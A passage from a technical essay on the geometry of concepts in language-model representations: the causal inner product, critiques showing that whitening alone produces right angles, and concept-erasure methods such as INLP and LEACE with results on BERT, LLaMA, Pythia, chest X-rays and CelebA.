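The causal inner product is thus the ordinary inner product of whitened output vectors, which also underlies Mahalanobis distance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing D = I. The basis concepts are orthogonal under Cov(γ)⁻¹ for any D, but the choice of D affects the angles between their combinations. If an inner product gives two basis directions squared lengths of 9 and 1 instead of equal ones, the cosine between their sum and difference is 0.8 instead of 0.

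Four words in a plane illustrate the third step. The vector a = (1, 0) stands for sex and b = (1, 1) for language, and they are 45° apart. "King" is at −a − b, "queen" at a − b, "roi" at −a + b and "reine" at a + b. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). This gives aᵀCov⁻¹b = 0, so whitening widens the angle between a and b from 45° to 90°. If the vocabulary lacks "reine", sex and language become correlated, and the angle after whitening is 60°. Any three words that form a triangle would give the same angle, because whitening makes every triangle equilateral.

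The inner product solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates because whitening cancels the effect of any A and β on the angles. But the triangle shows that an angle can be independent of the coordinates and still carry no information about the words.

### Tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, including verb forms, countries and capitals, and pairs of languages, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. For every concept except "thing ⇒ part", the difference between the two words in a pair matched the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. After whitening, most concepts were nearly orthogonal. Most exceptions were between plausibly related concepts, such as different verb forms. Capitalisation also overlapped with most of the language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

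The researchers also steered the model by adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W to its context vectors. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" and then, with a larger step, to "queen". In tests like this, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" hardly changed.

This test is less independent of the angles than it appears. Adding a vector at the model's last step changes the log-odds between two words by exactly the inner product of that vector with the difference between the words' output vectors, whatever the context. Measuring the effect on "King" and "king" therefore measures a whitened inner product again. The test can confirm a prediction only for words that were not used to estimate the direction.

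### Categories and simplexes

A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), extended the theory to categories such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. An ideal direction for "animal" would raise the scores of all animal words equally, since otherwise it would favour some animals over others, such as dogs over cats. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with this direction, and all other words must have an inner product of zero if the origin is suitably placed. The value shared by a category's words gives its vector a length as well as a direction, so one category vector can be subtracted from another.

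They prove that the following pairs are orthogonal if such ideal vectors exist:

- "animal" and the difference "mammal − animal";
- "animal" and the contrast "bird − mammal";
- the contrasts "animal − plant" and "bird − mammal".

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" starts from the idea that making a model more likely to mention an animal should not change the relative probabilities of bird and mammal. It also proves that k mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any probabilities. If three categories lay on one line, moving along it could not change the probability of one without changing the ratio between the other two.

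In this sense, k vectors form a simplex if they span k − 1 dimensions, as three points do when they are not on one line. Its sides need not be equal, unlike those of the regular simplex that neural collapse produces.

The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and represents each as a vector with 2,048 dimensions. They covered 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. A variant of linear discriminant analysis estimated each category's vector. Parent vectors were nearly orthogonal to the differences between child and parent vectors, as predicted. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results.

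### The same pictures from nonsense categories

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, ran the published code on inputs where they did not expect this geometry:

- **Emotions.** Joy words scattered around zero on the axis for sadness. The critics had expected negative values, because the two emotions are opposites.
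- **Nonsense categories.** Five groups of about 100 unrelated objects, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same right angles and simplexes as the animals.
- **Random vectors.** When random numbers replaced Gemma's trained output vectors, the animal categories still produced both patterns.

They also object that a word pair does not identify a concept. "King" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards.

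### Why whitening produces right angles

The simplest case is a vocabulary with no more words than dimensions. Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. Suppose their output vectors are linearly independent. Subtracting the mean makes them sum to zero, so they span five dimensions, and whitening gives the data equal variance in each of the five. If the whitened vectors are the rows of a matrix Y, their inner products are

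YYᵀ = 6I − J,

where J is the matrix of ones. Each vector has a squared length of 5, and each pair has an inner product of −1 and thus a cosine of −1/5. The critique describes these vectors as orthogonal, which ignores the effect of centring. They form a regular simplex, whatever the tokens mean.

Contrasts between them are nevertheless exactly orthogonal when the contrasts share no tokens. A contrast is a weighted sum whose weights add up to zero, such as a − b. For two contrasts with weights pᵢ and qᵢ, the J term disappears and the inner product is 6 Σ pᵢqᵢ. For a − b and d − e, this is zero because every product pᵢqᵢ is zero.

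The critics invent a hierarchy for the six tokens. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", while d, e and f are "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant" and b is a "nant". Let the vector for each category be the average of its tokens. (The critique uses the sum, for which the first relation below fails.) The inner products are:

| | blegg | lant | nant |
|---|---|---|---|
| blegg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| rube | −1 | −1 | −1 |

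The product of blegg with either lant − blegg or lant − nant is 1 − 1 = 0, and the product of blegg − rube with lant − nant is also zero. All three predicted relations therefore hold exactly, even though the categories are meaningless. Blegg and rube point in opposite directions because the six vectors sum to zero.

This result does not apply exactly to Gemma, which has far more tokens than dimensions. Golechha and colleagues therefore consider random directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, which corresponds to an angle about 1.3° away from a right angle.

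After whitening, word vectors arranged by training have the same typical cosine as random ones. Let the N whitened vectors be the rows of Y, so that YᵀY = N·I. The squared inner products of all N² pairs then sum to tr((YᵀY)²) = N²d, so their average is d. The average squared length is also d. If all the vectors have equal length, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore about 1/√d for trained and random vectors alike. Since whitening makes most words nearly orthogonal regardless of training, only the pattern of exceptions can be evidence about the model.

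Another reason nonsense categories look so tidy is that each word contributes to its own category's average. For 100 random words in 2,048 dimensions, this contribution alone gives the words an average projection of 1, on a scale where the category's average vector is at 1. Random overlaps with the other 99 words add noise with a standard deviation of √(100/2,048), or about 0.22. Words outside the category have projections of 0 ± 0.22. A plot that includes the words used to compute the average therefore shows them well separated from the other words, even though the category is meaningless.

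One reader made a similar point in a comment on the critique. The follow-up paper plots words in the plane of "animal" and "mammal", and mammal words appear in the upper right, but they would land there anyway because they helped determine both directions. After looking at the code, the commenter added that the vertical axis appeared to be the "mammal" vector with its "animal" component removed, which makes the axes perpendicular by construction. The objection also applies to the critics' nonsense plot, so neither plot can show whether the concepts are orthogonal.

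### Replies and controls

Park replied that the critics' emotion plot contained no vector for joy. Estimating the sadness and joy vectors from the critics' own word lists gave a cosine of 0.22 between them. This is ten times the typical value for random directions, so the vectors are not orthogonal. The cosine is positive, perhaps because both categories consist of emotion words. Subtracting the average emotion instead of the average word could easily make it negative.

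Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines. The published version of the follow-up includes several for the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors.

| Output vectors | Words used for estimation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | all | near 0 |
| Original, with a random category as parent | all | far below 0 |
| Shuffled among the words | all | near 0 |
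| Original | separate 70% sample for each category | near 0 |
| Shuffled among the words | separate 70% sample for each category | about −0.2 |

The comparison with a random parent shows that the result does not follow merely from nearly all vectors being orthogonal. If the child c and the parent p are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The cosine is zero only if c is the sum of p and a vector orthogonal to p.

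Shared words are enough to produce that component. Suppose a parent category has n words whose vectors are mutually orthogonal, each with squared length d. The average of these vectors has squared length d/n. Its inner product with the average of any subset of them is also d/n, so the difference between the two averages is orthogonal to the parent's average. Shuffled vectors therefore still give right angles when the estimates use all the words.

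With separate samples, this overlap is no longer exact. Each average is noisier, which raises the parent's squared length to d/(0.7n) but leaves its inner product with the child at d/n on average. For shuffled vectors, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the child makes up half of the parent and −0.16 if it makes up a quarter, consistent with the reported −0.2. For the original vectors, the cosine stays near zero because words in a real category share a component that any large sample can estimate well.

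This control is good evidence that the shared component exists, but weaker evidence for exact orthogonality. If several child categories divide a parent's words among them and each category's vector is a plain average of its word vectors, the inner products between the parent and the child–parent differences average to zero, weighted by category size, whatever the word vectors are. The only possible support for the theory is then how closely the individual values cluster around zero. The paper's estimates are not plain averages, but the researchers describe them as similar.

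Park and colleagues also repeated the calculation with centring but no whitening, and the right angles disappeared. They take this as support for the causal inner product, but the critics would expect the same result if whitening created the right angles.

### Which claims survive

The strongest result comes from held-out words. The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. On a scale where a category's members should be at 1 and other words at 0, the held-out members were near 1 for most categories. With shuffled vectors, they were near 0. Gemma's output vectors therefore contain directions for these categories. This finding does not depend on whitening, because whitening is an invertible linear map and cannot change whether a flat boundary separates a category's words from the others.

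The similarity between sibling categories also holds when checked against shuffling. "Bird" and "mammal" have clearly positive cosines in the original vectors, and across WordNet the cosines reflect distance in the hierarchy. After shuffling, siblings are nearly orthogonal. The best-supported angles are therefore ones that differ from 90°.

Finding a simplex reveals very little about the model, because any set of up to 2,049 points in general position forms one in 2,048 dimensions. Park replied that the contribution was to give category vectors a length, and that the theory predicts that words should gather at the corners. In Gemma, the words are somewhat scattered around them. A reader who commented on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, repeated the plot with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed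 simplexes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The distance from the corners to the centre could be a useful test if it were measured with held-out words.

The follow-up's steering results are harder to interpret. The researchers scaled a contrast between two parent categories to length one, added it, and measured the average change in log-odds over word pairs (± one standard deviation).

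| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast inside a category | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages on the right are small, but individual pairs change. A shift of 1.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three. Whitening alone would produce a similar spread, because the difference between two random whitened words has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, along any direction.

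The large effects on the left are also partly automatic, because the same words were used for both estimation and measurement. Two random groups of 50 words each in 2,048 dimensions would have averages about √(2,048 × 2/50) ≈ 9 apart, so adding their difference, scaled to length one, would shift their own contrast by about 9. For groups of 200 words, the shift would be about 4.5. The change of 14.42 is larger than chance would produce with groups of at least 50 words, but checking the other two values would require a shuffled control.

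### Overlapping concepts and human ratings

If related concepts overlap, forcing them apart could discard information. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested this against a survey in which people had rated words on scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. The test used 301 words and 28 scales. For each scale, the researchers took ten pairs of antonyms and averaged the differences between their vectors in a Gemma-3 model's embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. They then computed the cosine between each word's vector and this average direction.

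These cosines had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with the human ratings, depending on the scale. Whitening lowered the average correlation by about 20%, which would turn 0.50 into 0.40. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that the overlap between concepts reflects meaning, because people's judgements overlap too. For example, someone who rates a thing as soft also tends to rate it as kind. Without whitening, many pairs of scales had cosines of 0.1 to 0.3, while random directions in a space of more than 1,000 dimensions would rarely reach 0.1. The cosines between scales had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey.

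The match with the survey is strong evidence that the original angles contain information about meaning. The drop after whitening is weaker evidence, because amplified noise could make a direction estimated from only ten word pairs less accurate even if whitening removes no meaningful overlap. One could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the scales that overlap most with others also lose the most accuracy.

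*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* gives another reason to examine the original vectors. It derives a hierarchy from the tendency of related words to occur together. The directions with the most variance separate broad branches of WordNet, and those with less variance separate finer branches. The same pattern appears in Gemma 2B's output vectors. Whitening the vocabulary could hide this broad-to-fine order because it makes the variances equal.

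Other work favours whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an autoencoder trained on unwhitened output vectors learned features with no coherent meaning. Its evidence is a set of examples. Whitening may have helped mainly by making training easier. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the causal inner product.

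### When an angle counts as evidence

An angle between concepts is evidence about a model if it differs from the angle that the same procedure gives for shuffled or random vectors. The control has to repeat every step, including centring, whitening and the choice of words, because each can produce right angles. When two categories share words, comparing their cosine with 0.022 is not enough, and the analyst should also estimate the two concepts from separate words.

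An angle is also informative if it predicts the effect of an intervention and that prediction isn't true by definition. Kozlowski and colleagues shifted a word's embedding along one scale and prompted the model to rate the word on another. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to rate it as kind. This side effect grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales, and averaged up to about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model. The shifted vector passes through every layer before the model produces its output, so the relation does not follow from algebra alone, as it does in the log-odds test at the last step. Kozlowski and colleagues did not check whether whitened cosines would predict the side effects better.

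In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), who include some of the theory's original proponents, replace the single inner product with one that varies with the context. They measure the distance between two context vectors by how much the model's predictions differ. To steer a model towards a concept, they add a linear probe β for that concept to the average output vector, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities in that context. They then find the context vector that produces this new average. They prove that this method, dual steering, changes the predictions as little as possible for a given change in the probe's score. If the concept varies independently of the rest of the output, dual steering also minimises side effects.

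For a small step t, dual steering moves the context vector by

t · Cov(γ | λ)⁻¹β,

where Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the output vectors when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. The original method has the same form but counts all tokens equally. After "Long live the", a few words such as "king" and "queen" carry much of the probability, so the two covariances can be very different.

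In one test on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers used a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", and steered the model's next word towards third-person verbs. Adding the probe directly to the context vector moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

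## Erasing a concept: making two classes coincide

While steering adds a concept to a model's activation vectors, concept erasure changes the vectors so that a classifier can no longer detect it. If the change is a linear map, its null space must contain the differences between the class means, so that the means coincide.

Researchers erase concepts either to limit bias or to test whether a model uses them. For example, a company that sorts job applicants by their biographies may want to remove gender from the biography vectors before it trains a classifier on them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a language model uses properties such as part of speech by removing them from its activations and measuring how its predictions changed. They found that a probe can detect a property very accurately even if the model doesn't rely on it to predict words.

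### Removing one probe direction at a time

Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced. INLP trains a linear probe to predict the concept, projects out the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats this on what remains until new probes fail. One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each contain part of the information about the concept.

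For example, suppose two equally common classes, labelled 1 and −1, have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in features x and y, and the covariance matrix of all points has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The covariance between the features and the label is (1, 0), so y is correlated with x but not with the label.

The best least-squares probe has weights proportional to (2, −1), because subtracting some of y cancels noise in x. Projecting out this direction moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), which are closer together but still different. If the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the best linear accuracy falls from 92% to 61%, still above 50%. A second round removes the only remaining direction, so every point maps to the origin.

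The probe in this example relies on a feature that isn't part of the concept, and real probes do the same. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe put weight on other features even under conditions that favoured using only the concept's features. Projecting out such a probe damages those other features too.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead projects out the difference between the two class means. In the example, this sends (x, y) to (0, y) and merges the means in one step. On word vectors, one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP did better on a test of biased word associations, but most of INLP's effects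 came after linear classifiers had stopped detecting gender, so the researchers doubt that it removes subtler traces of bias.

### When no linear predictor can beat a constant

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proved that erasure succeeds against linear predictors if and only if all the class means are equal. A linear predictor computes scores b + Wx from an input x. Erasure succeeds when no such predictor achieves a lower loss than the best constant predictor, which gives every input the same scores. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the scores, such as squared error or cross-entropy.

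Suppose first that every class has the same mean μ. Because the predictor is linear, its average scores over each class are its scores at the mean, b + Wμ. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at those average scores (Jensen's inequality). The predictor therefore does no better than one that always outputs b + Wμ.

For the converse, suppose that a constant is the best linear predictor under cross-entropy. This constant gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. Since it is optimal, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights for class i must be zero:

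pᵢ·E[X] − pᵢ·E[X | class i] = 0.

Dividing by pᵢ shows that each class mean equals the overall mean.

Covariance gives an equivalent condition. Let Zᵢ be 1 for members of class i and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(X, Zᵢ) = pᵢ·(E[X | class i] − E[X]),

which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix with these covariances as columns. An affine map x → Px + b changes it to PΣ_XZ. The map therefore erases the concept linearly exactly when the null space of P contains every column of Σ_XZ.

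### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Many maps meet this condition, including the useless one that sends everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that meets it with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the data with W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features.
2. Project out the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions in which the whitened features are correlated with the labels.
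3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

We can see why this is optimal by choosing axes in the whitened space so that the first few span the directions correlated with the labels. Each original feature is a weighted sum of the whitened coordinates, and erasing the concept requires the weights on the first few to be zero. Because the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, the mean squared change in a feature is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. This sum is smallest when the other weights stay the same, and the three steps leave them unchanged.

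For two classes, with σ for the covariance between features and label, the steps reduce to

r(x) = x − σ · σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ).

In the example, σ = (1, 0) and σᵀΣ⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3), so the formula subtracts x − y/2 from the first coordinate. LEACE therefore sends (x, y) to (y/2, y). The point (0, 2) becomes about (−0.42, 1.58) after whitening, (0.37, 1.37) after the projection and (1, 2) after the whitening is undone. The mean squared change is the variance of x − y/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For the orthogonal projection, which sends (x, y) to (0, y), the mean squared change is the variance of x, which is 2.

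Both maps delete x, but LEACE replaces it with y/2, the best linear prediction of x from y. This keeps as much of x as possible without letting a linear classifier recover the label. Such a map is called an oblique projection.

LEACE also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Applying an invertible matrix A to the data first changes σ to Aσ and Σ to AΣAᵀ, so the formula gives Ar(x) (for centred data). Orthogonal projection lacks this property because it depends on angles.

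### Gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, each labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They represented each biography by a vector from BERT's last layer. Removing a single dimension reduced the accuracy of a logistic regression predicting gender to chance.

The accuracy of a classifier for profession fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, but its gender bias fell much more. The gender gap for each profession is the share of women whose profession the classifier identified correctly minus the same share for men. The root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its proportion of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

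Retraining the profession classifier on the erased vectors brought accuracy back up to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. About two thirds of the earlier reduction in the gap disappeared, even though no linear classifier could detect gender. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that any linear score has the same average for all women as for all men, whereas the gap compares women and men within one profession.

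### Part of speech in language models

Belrose and colleagues also repeated the test of whether BERT uses part of speech, with 18 tags such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe still predicted the tags better than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, because the 18 class means differ from the overall mean in at most 17 independent directions.

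The two methods led to different conclusions about where BERT uses part-of-speech information. Erasing it with INLP harmed word prediction most at layer 6, while erasing it with LEACE had a mild effect up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more credible because INLP removed nearly half the dimensions, which makes its effect hard to attribute to part of speech.

They then erased part of speech from the input to every layer of larger language models from two families, LLaMA and Pythia. They fitted the maps one layer at a time because a change in one layer alters the vectors that reach the next. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The orthogonal projection removes the same covariance directions as LEACE but doesn't adjust for correlations between features. The last column gives the loss from predicting each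 token using only its overall frequency.

| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
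| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech. They add that using only the orthogonal projection would have made part of speech look more important than it is.

The same may be at least partly true of LEACE. In three of the Pythia models, the loss after LEACE is higher than the loss from ignoring the context. A model that only lacked information about part of speech should not do worse than that, so the erasure must also have disrupted other computations. In some models, LEACE initially made the vectors grow until the computation failed. The researchers prevented this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance.

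The random control is also inconclusive, because seventeen random directions out of several thousand usually contain very little of the variance, whereas the directions that separate nouns from verbs may contain a lot. A fairer control would remove directions with the same variance but no connection to part of speech.

### What equal means leave behind

Classes with equal means can still be easy to tell apart, as with "country" in the small text classifier. If half of one class lies at x = −2 and half at x = 2, while the other class lies at x = 0, LEACE changes nothing because the means are already equal, but the absolute value of x still separates the classes perfectly.

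A flat boundary can still partly separate the classes here. If the classes are equally common, assigning every point above 1 to the first class and all others to the second is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. Logistic regression minimises a convex loss, so it gives every point the same score and does no better than chance.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measured how much of the concept a small neural network could recover after LEACE. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent.

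| Vectors | Erased concept | Before LEACE | After LEACE | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | gender | 100.0 | 96.3 | 50.0 |
| BERT vectors of biographies | gender | 99.4 | 98.6 | 53.5 |
| Vectors of tweets | race, inferred from dialect | 88.0 | 84.5 | 50.0 |

The biographies come from the same collection on which logistic regression had fallen to chance. When a linear probe fails after erasure, the class means coincide, but almost all the information may remain, and later nonlinear layers of the network may use it. In the tweet data, a nonlinear classifier's sentiment predictions still differed between the two dialect groups after LEACE. The difference, summed over the sentiment labels, fell only from 0.26 to 0.17.

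Strictly, the guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the map. On new data the class means differ slightly, so a linear probe may do a little better than chance.

### Erasing more than the mean

Nonlinear erasure tries to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class. Saillenfest and Lemberger do this by training a projection to make the projected classes as hard to distinguish as possible. On the biographies, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced the network's accuracy for gender to 55.9%. Accuracy for profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

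In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested earlier nonlinear methods against several kinds of classifier. Even after erasure with the best of these methods, classifiers still detected the concept with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the data set and setting. Some of the methods compute a fixed set of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly from them. This stops linear classifiers that use the same features, but a classifier that combines the features nonlinearly can still detect the concept. Akbari and colleagues instead penalise a general measure of statistical dependence between the erased vectors and the concept, which reduces the classifiers' accuracy to chance.

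Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the loss of other information. They train an encoder to turn each vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the concept label. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages dependence between z and the label. On the BERT biographies, with accuracy for gender at about 56%, their method kept accuracy for profession at about 74%. The method of Akbari and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels.

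Simai and colleagues prove that z keeps everything except the concept if the reconstruction is perfect and z is exactly independent of the concept. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping. Gender and profession are associated in the biographies, so the guarantee does not strictly apply there.

Perfect erasure can sometimes preserve all other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes two classes that each consist of two equally likely points. A map can send one point from each class to *a* and the other to *b*. The output carries no information about the class, but anyone who knows the class can recover the original point. Building such a map requires knowing the full distribution of each class, which is hard to estimate in hundreds of dimensions. Belrose and colleagues suspect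 that no general method can reliably stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, because the concept could in principle be present in encrypted form.

### When the task and the concept are associated

Erasing a concept usually has to preserve some other information, such as a diagnosis. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves that these two goals conflict if the task label W and the sensitive attribute Z are statistically associated. Its main example is a hospital that shares vectors of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The vectors also show whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment.

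A pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not a tube is present. Its average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. But global erasure, which ignores the diagnosis, requires these two averages to be equal.

Let β be the difference between the two percentages, here 0.77, and let g₁ and g₀ be the average scores with and without a pneumothorax. If the score's average depends only on the diagnosis, the averages for the two tube groups differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Erasure makes this difference zero, so if β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀ and the score can't detect the diagnosis. After global erasure, a linear score that still detects the diagnosis must therefore also depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

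He and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. A simple version of their illustration places the mean of each group of images at (W, Z), where each label is 0 or 1. The means of the two tube groups are then (0.88, 1) and (0.11, 0), which differ by (0.77, 1). Erasure has to remove this slanted direction, leaving only the coordinate W − 0.77Z.

| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −0.77 |
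| Pneumothorax | 1 | 0.23 |

Both columns now have the same average, 0.11, when each diagnosis is weighted by how common it is within that column. But in each row the tube still lowers the value by 0.77, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the value whether the patient has a tube. The diagnosis is now harder to detect when comparing patients who have both a pneumothorax and a tube (0.23) with patients who have neither (0).

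Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the differences between tube groups within each diagnosis. In these coordinates it deletes the vertical direction and leaves W. The tube then affects the remaining coordinate only through the diagnosis, which the hospital meant to share anyway. The method uses the LEACE formula with up to two directions, one for each diagnosis. Fitting it requires both tube and diagnosis labels, but it can then be applied to new images without labels.

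Nonlinear erasure doesn't avoid the conflict. He and colleagues prove that if the erased vectors are fully independent of Z but still informative about an associated W, they must carry some information about Z once W is known. This dependence can arise even when W and Z aren't associated. For example, if W and Z are independent coin flips and the erased vector records only whether they match, the vector by itself gives no information about Z, but combined with W it determines Z completely.

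### Results on chest X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested both versions on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, using vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays. The table shows AUC values, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
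| The same, with a linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common privacy checks here, but an attacker can still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. In the first check, a linear probe for the tube has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the map. In the second, the best attack without the diagnosis reaches 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. Task-conditional LEACE is no safer among patients with the same diagnosis, but it avoids about three quarters of LEACE's loss in linear detection of pneumothorax.

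Part of what a linear attacker recovers comes from fitting the map on one set of patients and applying it to another. To isolate the effect that the proof predicts, He and colleagues also fitted the map to the same vectors they released. A linear attacker then reached 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The direct effect on linear attackers is therefore modest, and most of the remaining leakage is nonlinear.

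The estimate for patients without a pneumothorax is uncertain because only 170 of their images show a tube. The study also covers only one medical attribute.

He et al. ran a larger test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They examined 85 pairs of attributes with four image networks, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. After LEACE, linear probes again scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting, and 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs. Small neural networks scored 0.863 to 0.903. Among photographs with the same task label, the best attacks scored 0.860 to 0.900, so LEACE had removed less than a tenth of what the original vectors revealed.

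How much the task-conditional version helped depended on the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it avoided about two thirds of the linear loss that comes from comparing photographs with different values of the sensitive attribute. In the third with the weakest associations, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

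An analyst can often estimate the loss from global erasure in advance. Assuming roughly Gaussian scores, He and colleagues derived a formula that predicts this part of the loss from the original vectors. It explained 92% to 96% of the variation between the CelebA pairs, but it overestimated the loss on the X-rays, predicting 0.146 when the measured value was 0.128.

### Interpreting a change in behaviour

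The X-ray results also matter for experiments that erase a concept to find out whether a model uses it. After LEACE erased the chest-tube concept, the AUC for linear detection of pneumothorax fell by 0.176. Removing only the differences that the tube makes within each diagnosis lowered the AUC by just 0.042, so most of the larger drop came from removing a direction that the tube shares with the diagnosis. The larger drop therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relied heavily on the tube.

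The classifier probably used the tube to some extent. On the original vectors, its pneumothorax score predicted the presence of the tube with an AUC of 0.909, higher than the diagnosis alone would explain. The drop after LEACE shows that the erased direction held useful information, but not how much of that information was about the tube.

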